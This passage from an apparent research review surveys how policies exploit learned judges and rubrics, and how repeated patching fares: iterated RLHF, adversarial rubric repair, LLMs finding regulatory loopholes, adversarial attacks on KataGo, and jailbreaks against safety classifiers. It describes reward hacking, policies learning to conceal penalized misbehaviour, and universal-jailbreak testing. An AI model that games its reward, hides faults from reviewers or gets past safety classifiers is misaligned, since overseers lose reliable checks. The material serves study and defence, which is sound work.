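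The source of the labels also matters. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the judge at every step without new human labels. The judge scores a group of the policy's answers, discards the ambiguous ones, and learns from the rest as positive or negative examples. This may sharpen judgements that are already roughly right. But if the judge confidently overrates an exploit, it will treat the exploit as a positive example, and the update can strengthen the error. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also makes small, repeated updates, but uses information from the policy to do so. It argues that most other methods let a policy keep exploiting the same weaknesses.

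A theoretical argument suggests that retraining can reinforce errors even when the labels are correct. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy's answers affect the next judge, because they become its training data. A policy that took this into account would maximize

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\ \mathcal I(x,y) \rangle$$

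Here $\mathcal I(x,y)$ is the change in the judge's parameters if this answer got slightly more weight in its next round of training, and $\bar g$ is the direction of change that would raise the policy's average score. If the judge currently overrates an answer, training on the true label will usually lower the scores of similar answers, making the second term negative. A policy trained with this term would therefore tend to avoid exploits. Ordinary training leaves it out, so it rewards high scores from the current judge and ignores how the policy's answers will change the next one.

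In simulations by Gauthier and colleagues, the process was especially likely to go wrong when the judge was too simple to represent true quality. To take an invented example, suppose medium-length answers are best, but the judge can only learn that longer is better or that shorter is better. Trained on short answers, it learns to favour length, and the policy writes very long ones. Retrained on those alone, it learns to favour brevity, and the next policy writes single words. Retraining only on the latest answers keeps switching the judge between these two errors. A more flexible judge trained on both sets of answers could learn that medium length is best.

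The example fits two of Wolf and colleagues' findings, that judges did better with data from every round and that larger judges did better than smaller ones. It may also explain the overly brief counselling replies, although nobody has tested this. Gauthier and colleagues assume in their proofs that a dataset determines a single best judge, which is not generally true of large neural networks. Their remedy, a penalty that stands in for the missing term, produced better answers than standard iterated training in a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model.

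### Why the results differ

The three main experiments gave different results partly because they were different repairs.

| | Listed habits | Relabelled answers | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers added to the data | Replies with a known fault | Everything sampled from the latest policy | Answers that divide two judges |
| Who decides which answer is better | A language model, with help from the old judge | The gold model | The selection rule |
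| New pairs | About 15,000 at once | 1,000 per round | About 1,000 per round |
| Judges trained after the original | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Result for a new policy | Quality rose, then fell again | Smaller losses each round | Two to three times as many useful steps |

The number of labels explains little, and their coverage probably mattered more. The largest patch had the least convincing result, while the repairs with about 1,000 pairs per round did better. Suppose an unnoticed exploit makes up 30 per cent of an optimized policy's answers. If the developer samples 1,000 pairs and has them all labelled correctly, about 420 will contain exactly one exploit, and nearly all of those labels will count against it. A patch targeted at known exploits will include no labels deliberately chosen to penalize this one, and may even favour it if the old judge helps choose the good examples.

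Full relabelling is much less useful against rare exploits. An exploit that appears in 0.1 per cent of answers will be in only about two of the 1,000 pairs, but it may become common once the more frequent exploits are gone. A targeted search can supply hundreds of examples of it if someone knows what to look for. A developer could therefore use relabelling for exploits that are currently common and targeted pairs for rare or especially harmful ones.

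Bukharin and colleagues also let the flawed judge help choose the preferred answers, but those answers came from a policy that had not yet trained against it. Baldo and colleagues took theirs from a training run that was already raising the judge's score, so undiscovered exploits had had time to spread. They also required a score in the top quarter rather than just above average. Both differences make it more likely that Baldo and colleagues' preferred answers contained exploits.

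The experiments also measured success differently. In Wolf and colleagues' work, the same gold model labelled the answers and graded the final policy, so each round of labels brought the judge closer to the final measure. Baldo and colleagues' judge learned mainly from psychologists' preferences, but the benchmark used separate criteria, so even a judge that predicted those preferences perfectly might have led to a lower benchmark score. Their test is closer to real use, where no one has direct access to the gold standard, but it can't separate the judge's errors from differences between the psychologists' preferences and the benchmark's criteria.

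The policies also did not face the same amount of optimization. Wolf and colleagues' policies trained for 6,000 steps and Baldo and colleagues' for 200, but the steps differed in size and the policies differed greatly in capability, so the step counts are not comparable. With an ordinary judge, Bukharin and colleagues' policies performed best after about 50 steps in the simulated setting and about 80 with real data. Tripling the useful length of such a run is valuable if the developer plans to stop there, but it doesn't show what would happen over thousands of steps.

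A fairer comparison would give each method the same original judge, the same policy and the same number of labels, all from people who could not see the old judge's scores. It would then train fresh policies against the retrained judges until quality fell, and have reviewers count old and new exploits in the policies' answers using the same definitions throughout. None of these experiments made this comparison, so they cannot show whether targeted labels are worse than general ones or whether the problem was how Baldo and colleagues chose their targeted labels.

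## Patching written criteria and rules

Most of the repairs described so far changed the judge's weights, but developers can repair some judges just by editing text. A general language model can grade answers against a rubric, a list of written criteria with points for each. When a policy learns to collect points without doing the task, the developer adds or rewrites a criterion and leaves the grading model unchanged.

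In a common version, the grading model decides separately whether an answer *y* meets each criterion. Let *p*ⱼ be the points for criterion *j*, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for an error, and let *M*(*y*) be the set of criteria that the grader considers met. The score is

$$r(y) = \frac{\sum_{j \in M(y)} p_j}{\sum_{j:\, p_j > 0} p_j}$$

An answer that contains everything on the list and makes none of the listed errors scores 1.

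Anyone can read a patch to written criteria before training starts, but a developer who retrains a judge on labelled exploits has to run tests to find out what it learned. Adding a criterion also doesn't change the grader's verdicts on the other criteria, while retraining can change the score of any answer.

A patched criterion covers only the exploits its wording describes. A judge retrained on responses that falsely claim to have checked the result might also learn to reject invented sources, but a criterion that deducts points for "claiming to have checked the result without showing a calculation" won't affect invented sources, however capable the grader is. Editing the criteria also does little about a grader that misapplies them, for example by accepting an empty opening phrase as a solution.

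### Attacking a rubric, repairing it and attacking again

In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics before training a policy on them. Their method, RRI, has a language model write medical tasks and a rubric for each one. Nearly 99 per cent of these rubrics were exploitable as first written. Many criteria only required an answer to mention a topic, so an answer could name every expected topic and still be useless.

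RRI repairs each rubric in four steps.

1. *Attack.* An adversary reads the rubric and writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
2. *Compare.* The grader scores both. The rubric passes only if the honest answer leads by more than 0.20.
3. *Repair.* If the rubric fails, the model revises the task and the rubric together. It keeps a new positive criterion only if the honest answer meets it and the exploit doesn't, and a new negative criterion only if the reverse is true.
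4. *Attack again.* The adversary writes a new exploit for the revised version. RRI adopts the revision only if this exploit has a smaller lead over the honest answer than the previous one had.

The task goes into training after at most two rounds, even if the adversary still wins. The test resembles the stopping condition for patching, with one attack used as a proxy for the best exploit a policy could reach.

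RRI continues to repair the rubric during training, now using the policy's own answers. It looks for pairs in which the answer with the higher rubric score loses a comparison made without the rubric. It then adds criteria that separate the two answers, and the adversary attacks the new rubric.

One of these repairs concerned a teaching summary about injuries to the joint between the collarbone and the breastbone. The exploit scored 1.00 and the better answer 0.47. The rubric had given credit for mentioning why a missed backward displacement matters. The repair added a 6-point criterion requiring the specific fact that roughly 30 per cent of backward dislocations compress structures in the chest. The table below shows approximate scores, given that the original rubric had 19 positive points. The last row is hypothetical.

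| | Exploit | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 19/19 = 1.00 | 9/19 = 0.47 |
| With the new criterion | 19/25 = 0.76 | 15/25 = 0.60 |
| If the exploit adds the required fact | 25/25 = 1.00 | 15/25 = 0.60 |

The new criterion cuts the exploit's lead from 0.53 to 0.16, but copying one sentence into the exploit would raise it to 0.40. That sentence would make the exploit slightly less useless, because it contains a fact that doctors need. With enough criteria of this kind, the easiest way to score well could be to write a reasonably good answer.

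### Why the results show both relocation and shrinkage

While a 9-billion-parameter policy trained, RRI handled 540 exploit cases on 287 tasks and added 1,451 criteria. After the first repair, the adversary still found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84 per cent).

Dai and colleagues recorded 2,796 tasks in which the adversary beat the rubric and RRI then revised it before training. After the revisions, the average lead of a fresh exploit over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01, and the share of tasks on which the honest answer led rose from 0.1 per cent to 33 per cent.

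A smaller lead gives an exploit a smaller advantage in training. If half the answers to a task were exploits and half were honest, a lead of 0.43 would put each exploit 0.215 above the average, while a lead of 0.01 would put it only 0.005 above, so training would barely favour it. By this measure, the repairs reduced the exploits' advantage considerably, even though the adversary kept finding exploits.

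However, results varied widely between tasks. On about two thirds of the repaired tasks, a deliberately useless answer still scored at least as high as an honest one. Only 22 per cent of the repaired rubrics met the original standard of a 0.20 lead for the honest answer.

The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. RRI adopted only revisions that had reduced the measured lead, so it kept some for which the lead had fallen by chance. If revisions had no effect and repeated measurements varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, those that appeared to help would still show an average fall of about 0.11. The reported fall was 0.37 per adopted revision, so chance is unlikely to explain most of it.

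During the attacks, the grader also had an extra instruction not to give credit for restating the request or deferring to guidelines. The policy was trained without that instruction, so an exploit that failed the test could still have earned points in training. Revising the task along with the rubric is another complication, because the new task may have been easier to answer honestly.

The best evidence that the repairs helped comes from HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians. A policy trained without the adversary scored 0.506, and one trained with it scored 0.533. On difficult tasks, the score rose from 0.370 to 0.427. This result comes from training against the repaired rubrics, so it is stronger evidence than a replay of old exploits would be. But the gain may not come from fewer exploits, because training on criteria that require specific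 facts also teaches the policy to supply those facts. The two policies also differ by the whole process of attack and repair, so comparing them can't show how much the second attack contributed.

### Adding requirements or penalizing errors

Dai and colleagues classified 12,147 exploit cases from runs on medical, legal, financial and scientific tasks. About a third contained wrong or unsafe material that no criterion penalized. Ambiguous criteria accounted for 29 per cent, and in 14 per cent the rubric relied on a wrong, outdated or arbitrary answer. Missing requirements accounted for at most 1 per cent.

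Of the criteria added for the 9-billion-parameter policy, 81 per cent were new requirements. These can fix a vague criterion by requiring a specific fact, but they are less suited to errors that lose no points. In one case, an answer gave an 82-year-old patient one point for age on a stroke-risk scale instead of two. It also recommended a reduced dose of a blood thinner without showing that the patient qualified for it. The repair added criteria covering both problems, and the policy's reward on the task fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

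Suppose the repair had instead rewarded a follow-up plan that only the better answer contained. The better answer would have gained points and the new criterion would have passed RRI's test, but the two medical errors would still have gone unpenalized. The next exploit could have been an answer with a follow-up plan and the same two errors. A criterion can therefore separate two particular answers without fixing the reason one of them was overrated.

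Penalties cover only the errors they describe. A developer could write a broader criterion that penalizes any error in the stroke-risk score, but the grader would then need to know how to calculate the score correctly.

### Repairs that apply to many rubrics

RRI also revises the instructions used to write later tasks and rubrics. Over seventeen versions, it developed a short memo that bans criteria built on verbs such as "mentions", "addresses" and "discusses". Criteria should instead be checkable claims that connect two things, such as a finding and its implication, or a condition and the action it requires.

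A change like this can remove the same weakness from thousands of rubrics, including ones not yet written. With fixed instructions, the trained policy scored 0.424 on HealthBench Professional. Revising the instructions during training raised the score to 0.506, and adding the adversary raised it to 0.533. About three quarters of the total gain came before the adversary was added. The revised instructions also changed the choice of tasks, so better-written criteria may not account for all of that earlier gain.

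RRI measures progress by how far the exploit outscores the honest answer. When the exploit's score is already near its maximum, a more lenient rubric can shrink that gap by raising the honest answer's score. To keep the repair process from exploiting this measure, Dai and colleagues penalized versions of the memo that raised honest scores too far above their original level.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) also shares repairs between tasks, here for the verifiers that check AI agents' work. It argues that one round of patching is not enough because a single task can have several classes of exploit. Its attacker can read the verifier's source code, on the premise that defences built against a weaker attacker with this access should also stop a stronger attacker without it. RRI's adversary has a similar advantage because it reads the rubric. A policy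 that had to discover the criteria by trial and error would probably find replacements less often than the adversary's 84 per cent.

### What happens when the rules keep accumulating

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* followed patching for much longer, using simulated institutions with written regulations. A 30-billion-parameter policy model reads a regulation, the scoring scheme and all the patches so far, and writes a plan. A second language model identifies the plan's actions, estimates their consequences and scores them. Each successful loophole leads to a new rule in plain language. Any plan that violates a rule gets no reward, and a valid plan that beats the previous best score gets a bonus.

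The experimenters based 32 of the 72 institutions on real regulations with later amendments removed, and used those amendments to check whether the policy had found a genuine loophole. In runs of 10 iterations, the trained policy rediscovered 61 per cent of the amendments on average. The same model without training, prompted repeatedly with a growing list of patches, rediscovered 43 per cent.

One of the regulations covers airline tickets. Travellers can sometimes save money by booking a longer journey with a stopover at their real destination and skipping the last flight. After patches against this trick, the untrained model mostly suggested narrower versions of it for particular pairs of cities. The trained policy combined it with differences in fuel surcharges and ways to avoid detection, and one of its plans matched nine of the ten real amendments. Replacing a blocked exploit with a similar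 one, as the "nearest unblocked strategy" argument predicts, may therefore be more typical of a weak search than a strong one. Blocking a single loophole is also less likely to stop a plan that combines several.

Five of the runs continued for 100 iterations.

| Regulation | Loopholes found | Rules added | Iteration with the best score | Pass rate in the last iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
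| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The running total of loopholes can never fall, so its growth does not show that patching moved the exploits elsewhere. In four of the five runs, the policy reached its best score in the first 36 iterations and never beat it. The loopholes it found later were therefore worth less, which suggests that patching made the rules somewhat less exploitable. The low pass rates at the end may also mean that the rules had become effective, or they may mean that the rules had become so restrictive that even honest plans failed. In the second case, the patches had damaged the regulation as well as protecting it.

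Raising the penalties for bad outcomes was a poor substitute for closing loopholes. Penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first successful exploit, but the policy still found most of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed.

Another test pooled the loopholes found by different search methods and patched the most common one in each of five rounds. After every round, a language model judged which of the remaining strategies would still work. Many strategies from an evolutionary search, in which a language model combines and alters earlier plans, failed quickly under these shared patches because they often relied on the same weakness, though they had looked independent. The trained policy's strategies survived much longer, although closing a single strategy in isolation took about as many patches on average for either method.

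The quick failures suggest that patching reduces exploitability, since one patch can eliminate many apparently different exploits. But the test only replayed old strategies, so the survival rates are weak evidence of what a new attacker would find.

### Exploits that move and exploits that become harder to recognize

In runs such as the drug-patent and credit-card ones, later plans fitted the patch's wording but kept the old mechanism. The judge still overrated them for the same reason as before the patch, so the exploit had not moved to another family.

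Suppose a rubric rewards research summaries for supporting their claims with sources. A policy invents sources, so the developer adds a penalty for citing papers that don't exist. The exploit might then move to another criterion, with the policy dropping sources and padding its summaries to earn points there. Or the policy might cite real papers that are unrelated to its claims, and so still earn points for the appearance of evidence in a way that is harder to recognize.

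A check for nonexistent papers would find nothing in either case. Even Dynalize, which drops a penalty once no sampled reply triggers it, would count both as successes. However, a reader can notice padding almost immediately but has to open the paper to find an irrelevant citation. If reviewers spend the same time on each summary as before, they will report fewer exploits even if the summaries are just as bad.

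Penalizing detected misbehaviour can teach a policy to conceal it, because concealed misbehaviour avoids the penalty just as good behaviour does. Concealment can also make it harder to measure whether a repair worked. An exploit that has moved will still show up as lost quality if the gold standard is sound, but the gold standard may also miss an exploit that has become harder to recognize, especially if that standard is another rubric or a language model with similar weaknesses.

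Reviewers can reduce this risk by judging whether an answer is good instead of looking for the old exploit. RRI similarly compares the policy's answers without the rubric, so an answer can't win just by complying with the wording of a criterion. For the research summaries, reviewers would need to take a random sample, read the papers cited in it, and record how long it took to find each fault. If they found fewer faults than before the patch in the same number of fully checked summaries, the patch would probably have made the summaries more honest. If they found just as many but each took longer to find, the patch would mainly have made the exploit harder to see.

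## Repeated attack and repair in the game of Go

People who check a repaired judge's outputs may miss an exploit that has become harder to recognize. Researchers who repair a Go program don't have this problem, because the rules decide who won. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it.

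Repairs should also succeed easily in Go. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, so it has at most 362 choices per turn. The best programs play far better than any human, and they face no tradeoff between safety and quality, since avoiding traps is part of playing well. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, chose the game for these reasons and tested several repairs against newly trained attackers.

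### The first two attacks

The target was KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program. It learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. Before picking a move, the program searches through ways the game might continue. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches per move. With one visit, KataGo follows the network's first suggestion. The version from December 2023 was already superhuman at 64 visits.

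In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against frozen copies of KataGo. Each adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It started against weak versions of KataGo and, once it was winning often enough, moved on to versions that were stronger or searched more.

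The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games after training equivalent to about 20 days on one V100 GPU. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

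A second adversary, trained against the patched version, found the *cyclic attack*. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often falls only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits, a search that can take more than an hour per move. Amateurs beat the adversary easily.

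The cyclic attack worked just as well without the rule against early passing, so the patch had not created the weakness. The patch did make a successful attack take longer to find. In the second training run, the adversary needed 164 GPU-days to first beat KataGo playing without search, about eight times the compute used for the passing attack, and it had not yet found the cyclic attack. Training the finished adversary took 2,223 GPU-days.

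### KataGo trains on the cyclic attack

In December 2022, KataGo's creator, David Wu, set 0.08 per cent of its training games to start from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. He added more positions as online players found other forms of the attack, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits, so the retraining would have looked successful in a test that only replayed the old attack.

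The table shows the results of training adversaries against each new version. The last column counts only the additional training, because most of these adversaries started from an earlier adversary.

| KataGo version | Repairs by then | Attack | Visits | Adversary wins | Added GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | 5 months of cyclic positions | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 1,155 |
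| December 2023 | 1 year of cyclic positions | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 1,098 |
| December 2023 | 1 year of cyclic positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | About 1,700 |
| May 2024 | Positions from both December attacks as well | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 293 |

The *gift attack* is a different kind of exploit. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no good reason and then needs to take one back. Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position blocks the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues started this adversary from an early stage of the original run, before it discovered the cyclic attack. Wu later found that older versions of KataGo also misjudged the gift positions, so this weakness too was probably there before the repairs. The attack is much less effective when KataGo uses more than about 1,000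 visits.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both December attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91 per cent to zero at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring and won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536.

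The attacks seem to take less compute and succeed more often with each repair after the first, but a win rate can depend as much on how the attacker's training went as on the quality of the repair. The adversary trained against the May 2024 version also beat the December 2023 version in 35 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27 per cent for the adversary trained specifically against the December version. The December version was therefore easier to beat than the 27 per cent win rate indicated. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December adversary had settled on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve, and that its slow training schedule had also held it back.

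Starting from an existing adversary saved a lot of compute. Training the final adversary took 3,671 GPU-days in total, about 9 per cent of KataGo's training compute, but adapting it to the May 2024 version of KataGo took less than 1 per cent.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu devoted only a small share of training games to his repairs because he also wanted KataGo to stay strong in ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive repair on the June 2022 version. In each round, they trained a defender against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new defender. The defender played 18 per cent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

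| Round | Defender's training, GPU-days | Adversary's training, GPU-days | Most visits the adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Given 256 visits, each defender quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against the adversary it trained on, but it rarely reached 100 per cent. With at least 16 visits, it generally beat all the earlier adversaries too. Its training data included games from every previous round, which probably kept it from forgetting old attacks.

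The defenders did much worse against new attacks. The adversary from round 9 beat the final defender in 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary that had never played the earlier defenders, starting again from the early stage of the original run. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. It also used a cyclic attack, but it left many of its own stones open to capture while KataGo built a long ring. A third adversary, which began by passing for several moves, won 91 per cent at 512 visits.

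The repair also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo beat the final defender in 66 per cent of games, although the defender was still superhuman.

These attacks took less compute than the defender's whole training but more than the repairs. The round 9 adversary took 7,337 GPU-days, including all its earlier training, which is 26 per cent of the defender's total of 28,296. The outside adversary took 1,401, just under 5 per cent. Of the defender's total, 21,681 GPU-days went to the original KataGo and most of the rest to the adversaries it trained against. The nine repairs themselves took only 282 GPU-days, while the nine attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

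The lower percentages show that beating the program takes far fewer resources than building it. The factor of 18 matters more to a developer planning the next repair. Fixing a known attack takes few resources, but the developer also has to spend some on finding it, and a future attacker may need to find only one attack that the developer missed.

### Defenders that only looked robust

The round 9 adversary beat all the defenders, even at 4,096 visits. The defenders from rounds 5, 6 and 8 therefore still had the weakness, but their own adversaries had failed to exploit it and had done badly against them at 16 visits or more. A developer who stopped after any of those three rounds might have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

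This is partly because two of them had little training. Tseng and colleagues stopped rounds 6 and 8 after about 300 GPU-days because they no longer expected to reach high visit counts within their budget. The adversary in round 5 trained for much longer but improved slowly. Tseng and colleagues suspect that all three got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked, when a different one would have worked better.

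An adversary's slow progress is also a poor predictor of its later progress. Tseng and colleagues planned to stop round 7 after 200 million training steps, but at 190 million the adversary began improving noticeably faster, so they let it continue. The original cyclic adversary had made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked even when KataGo used far more search.

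These defenders might still have been somewhat harder to attack. Win rates rose more slowly in rounds 5, 6 and 8 than in round 9, which could mean that attacks on those defenders took more training to find. Tseng and colleagues consider bad luck equally plausible. Training several adversaries from different starting points against the same defender would help distinguish the two explanations. Playing later adversaries against earlier defenders, as Tseng and colleagues did, is a check that takes less compute. A developer of learned judges could similarly use earlier judges to score the exploits found in later rounds. If an earlier judge overrates those exploits, it was more exploitable than its own test suggested.

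### Fewer exploits or different ones

In one important respect, the results support the view that retraining moves exploits elsewhere. Apart from the gift attack, every new attack on the repaired programs was cyclic. The rings differed in size and position, and the stones inside them formed different shapes, but an amateur can usually defend against them all in the same way, by capturing the group inside the ring before losing the ring. The repaired programs learned to handle the forms they had trained on but not cyclic attacks in general. Protection in image classifiers often weakened when the type of attack changed, whereas the Go programs' protection failed even against new variants of the same type.

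Yet the repaired programs became harder to beat when they searched more. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary won 97 per cent of games against the original KataGo, while the round 9 adversary won 59 per cent against the final defender. The outside adversary was winning only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits when its progress stalled, and the adversary that began by passing won 5 per cent.

The nine rounds seem to have achieved much less when the defender searched little. After 500 GPU-days, the outside adversary was winning more than 60 per cent of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the original KataGo. Tseng and colleagues found that every defender was open to attack at a single visit.

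Tseng and colleagues also suspect that Wu's repairs had narrowed the range of attacks that work. Their cyclic adversary for the December 2023 version built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, needed more than 20 attempts to copy this attack successfully at 512 visits. But when he copied the larger ring from the May 2024 attack, he beat the same December version on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. Since an easier attack existed, the first adversary may have kept to one shape more because of its own limits than because KataGo had few other weaknesses.

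### A different kind of network

Researchers had used cyclic attacks to beat several other Go programs, which suggested a shared cause. KataGo and the others probably all used convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe and then misapply it to a group that forms a large ring.

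Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The network learned only from its own games and reached roughly the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. The original cyclic adversary, which had never played against the network, still won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, a new version of that adversary won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

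The result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause, though Tseng and colleagues don't exclude the possibility that a much deeper transformer would do better. The transformer wasn't trained on cyclic positions, so the experiment doesn't show how much such training would help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining both designs lost less often to the cyclic adversary. That adversary already existed, and a new one trained against the combined network might do better.

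The programs also shared a training method, self-play, in which a program plays only opponents with the same weaknesses. If neither side can capture a ring, training does little to teach either one to defend a ring. Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely remaining cause.

### Proposed remedies and later versions

Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. Finding attacks took the most resources, so they propose more efficient ways to generate them. One is latent adversarial training, which disturbs a network's internal activations directly and so doesn't require a complete game that triggers each mistake. They also suggest training with a varied population of opponents, which might discover strategies such as the cyclic attack without a separate adversary.

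Another proposal is to update the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it, because all the adversaries relied on playing many games against a program that didn't adapt to them. KataGo's ordinary updates were not enough to stop Tseng and colleagues' cyclic adversary for the December 2023 version, which trained against new versions released over several months and kept up with them. But Wu had not yet trained KataGo on that adversary's games, so this did not test a defence that adapts to its attacker.

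KataGo gained transformer networks in August 2026. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but doesn't mention cyclic attacks. There seems to be no published test of a newly trained adversary against the transformer networks. Better ordinary play would not show that these networks resist such attacks, since KataGo was already superhuman when the cyclic attack beat it. The older design also remains in use. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents cheat, uses a network with the same architecture as the December 2023 and May 2024 versions as its Go opponent.

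### From a Go program to a learned judge

KataGo plays the game, while a learned judge only scores what others produce. The closest thing to a judge inside KataGo is the network's estimate of its chance of winning, which the game's result can prove wrong. A reward model that scores an answer in one pass does no search, so it is more like KataGo at one visit, where none of the nine repairs was enough. A judge that reasons before giving a verdict uses more computation per answer, but it doesn't explore possible moves as KataGo's search does. Huang and colleagues also found that verifiers that reasoned first were easier to fool.

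Labels are also much better in Go. The rules score every finished game correctly and automatically, whereas people who label exploits can overlook a false claim or disagree about what makes an answer good. Mistaken labels therefore can't explain the failure to learn the whole cyclic family. Retraining a judge on a few forms of an exploit could leave the same kind of gap.

In other ways, the Go attackers are a harsher test than an ordinary policy. They had no realistic chance of beating a superhuman program by playing well, so they could earn a high reward only by finding an exploit, whereas a language model can often earn a good score by giving a good answer. The Go attackers also had no KL penalty keeping them close to sensible play, so they could pass for several moves or throw away stones. These differences may help explain why, in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, iterated RLHF reduced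 the quality lost in each round even though some overoptimization remained.

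## Safety classifiers and the cycle of jailbreaks and repairs

Like the Go adversaries, attackers of a language model with a safety classifier can gain only from an exploit. The classifier is a learned judge that reads a user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful request past both the classifier and the model's own training to refuse, so a successful jailbreak exploits the classifier.

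Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) defines as methods that work on nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject such as chemical weapons. A person without expertise would need help with many steps of a dangerous process, so one harmful answer would be much less useful to them than such a method.

### Learning from one example of each attack

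In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked how much a classifier could learn from a single observed attack. They doubted that anyone could build a classifier that resists every jailbreak, and proposed watching for new jailbreaks and quickly blocking all similar ones.

Peng and colleagues tested six published jailbreak strategies on three language models, using the same 8-billion-parameter classifier to screen requests to each model. They assumed the developer had seen one successful example of each strategy. They asked another language model to summarize how each example worked and write 1,000 variants of it aimed at other harmful requests. Finally, they retrained the classifier on these variants and on ordinary user queries.

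The success rate fell by 99.6 per cent for new attacks that used the same strategies and by 93.6 per cent for those that used altered versions. Peng and colleagues set the classifier's threshold to keep refusals of harmless requests about where they had been, so it hadn't simply become stricter. However, the harmless queries used for retraining and testing came from the same collection, so refusals might rise more in other kinds of conversation.

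When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier on only the six original examples, repeated many times, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12 per cent of the time on average. Training with the generated variants cut this to about 1.3 per cent. They also tried a filter that matched text patterns typical of the observed attacks. It worked well on the same strategies but lost much more of its effect on altered versions, as expected of a filter based only on wording.

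All the altered versions belonged to strategies the classifier had already seen, so the experiment is good evidence that a judge can generalize within an exploit family, but it does not test new families. Retraining on five strategies and attacking with the sixth would have done so. Peng and colleagues also chose the alterations themselves, whereas a new attacker would look for the alterations the retrained classifier handled worst. They acknowledge that attackers who knew about the method might design jailbreaks around it. KataGo also beat the old cyclic adversary after retraining, but then lost to new forms of the same attack.

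### Four versions of Anthropic's classifiers

The AI company Anthropic trains its classifiers on exploits without waiting for outsiders to find them. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of each. They made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by applying known jailbreak techniques. They also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. One classifier checked requests, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway.

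Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on it. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody got all ten in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but the system had kept sending its author text after the classifier flagged it, because of a software error that retraining could not have fixed.

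The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use. A later version blocked more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts held out from training, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone, and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

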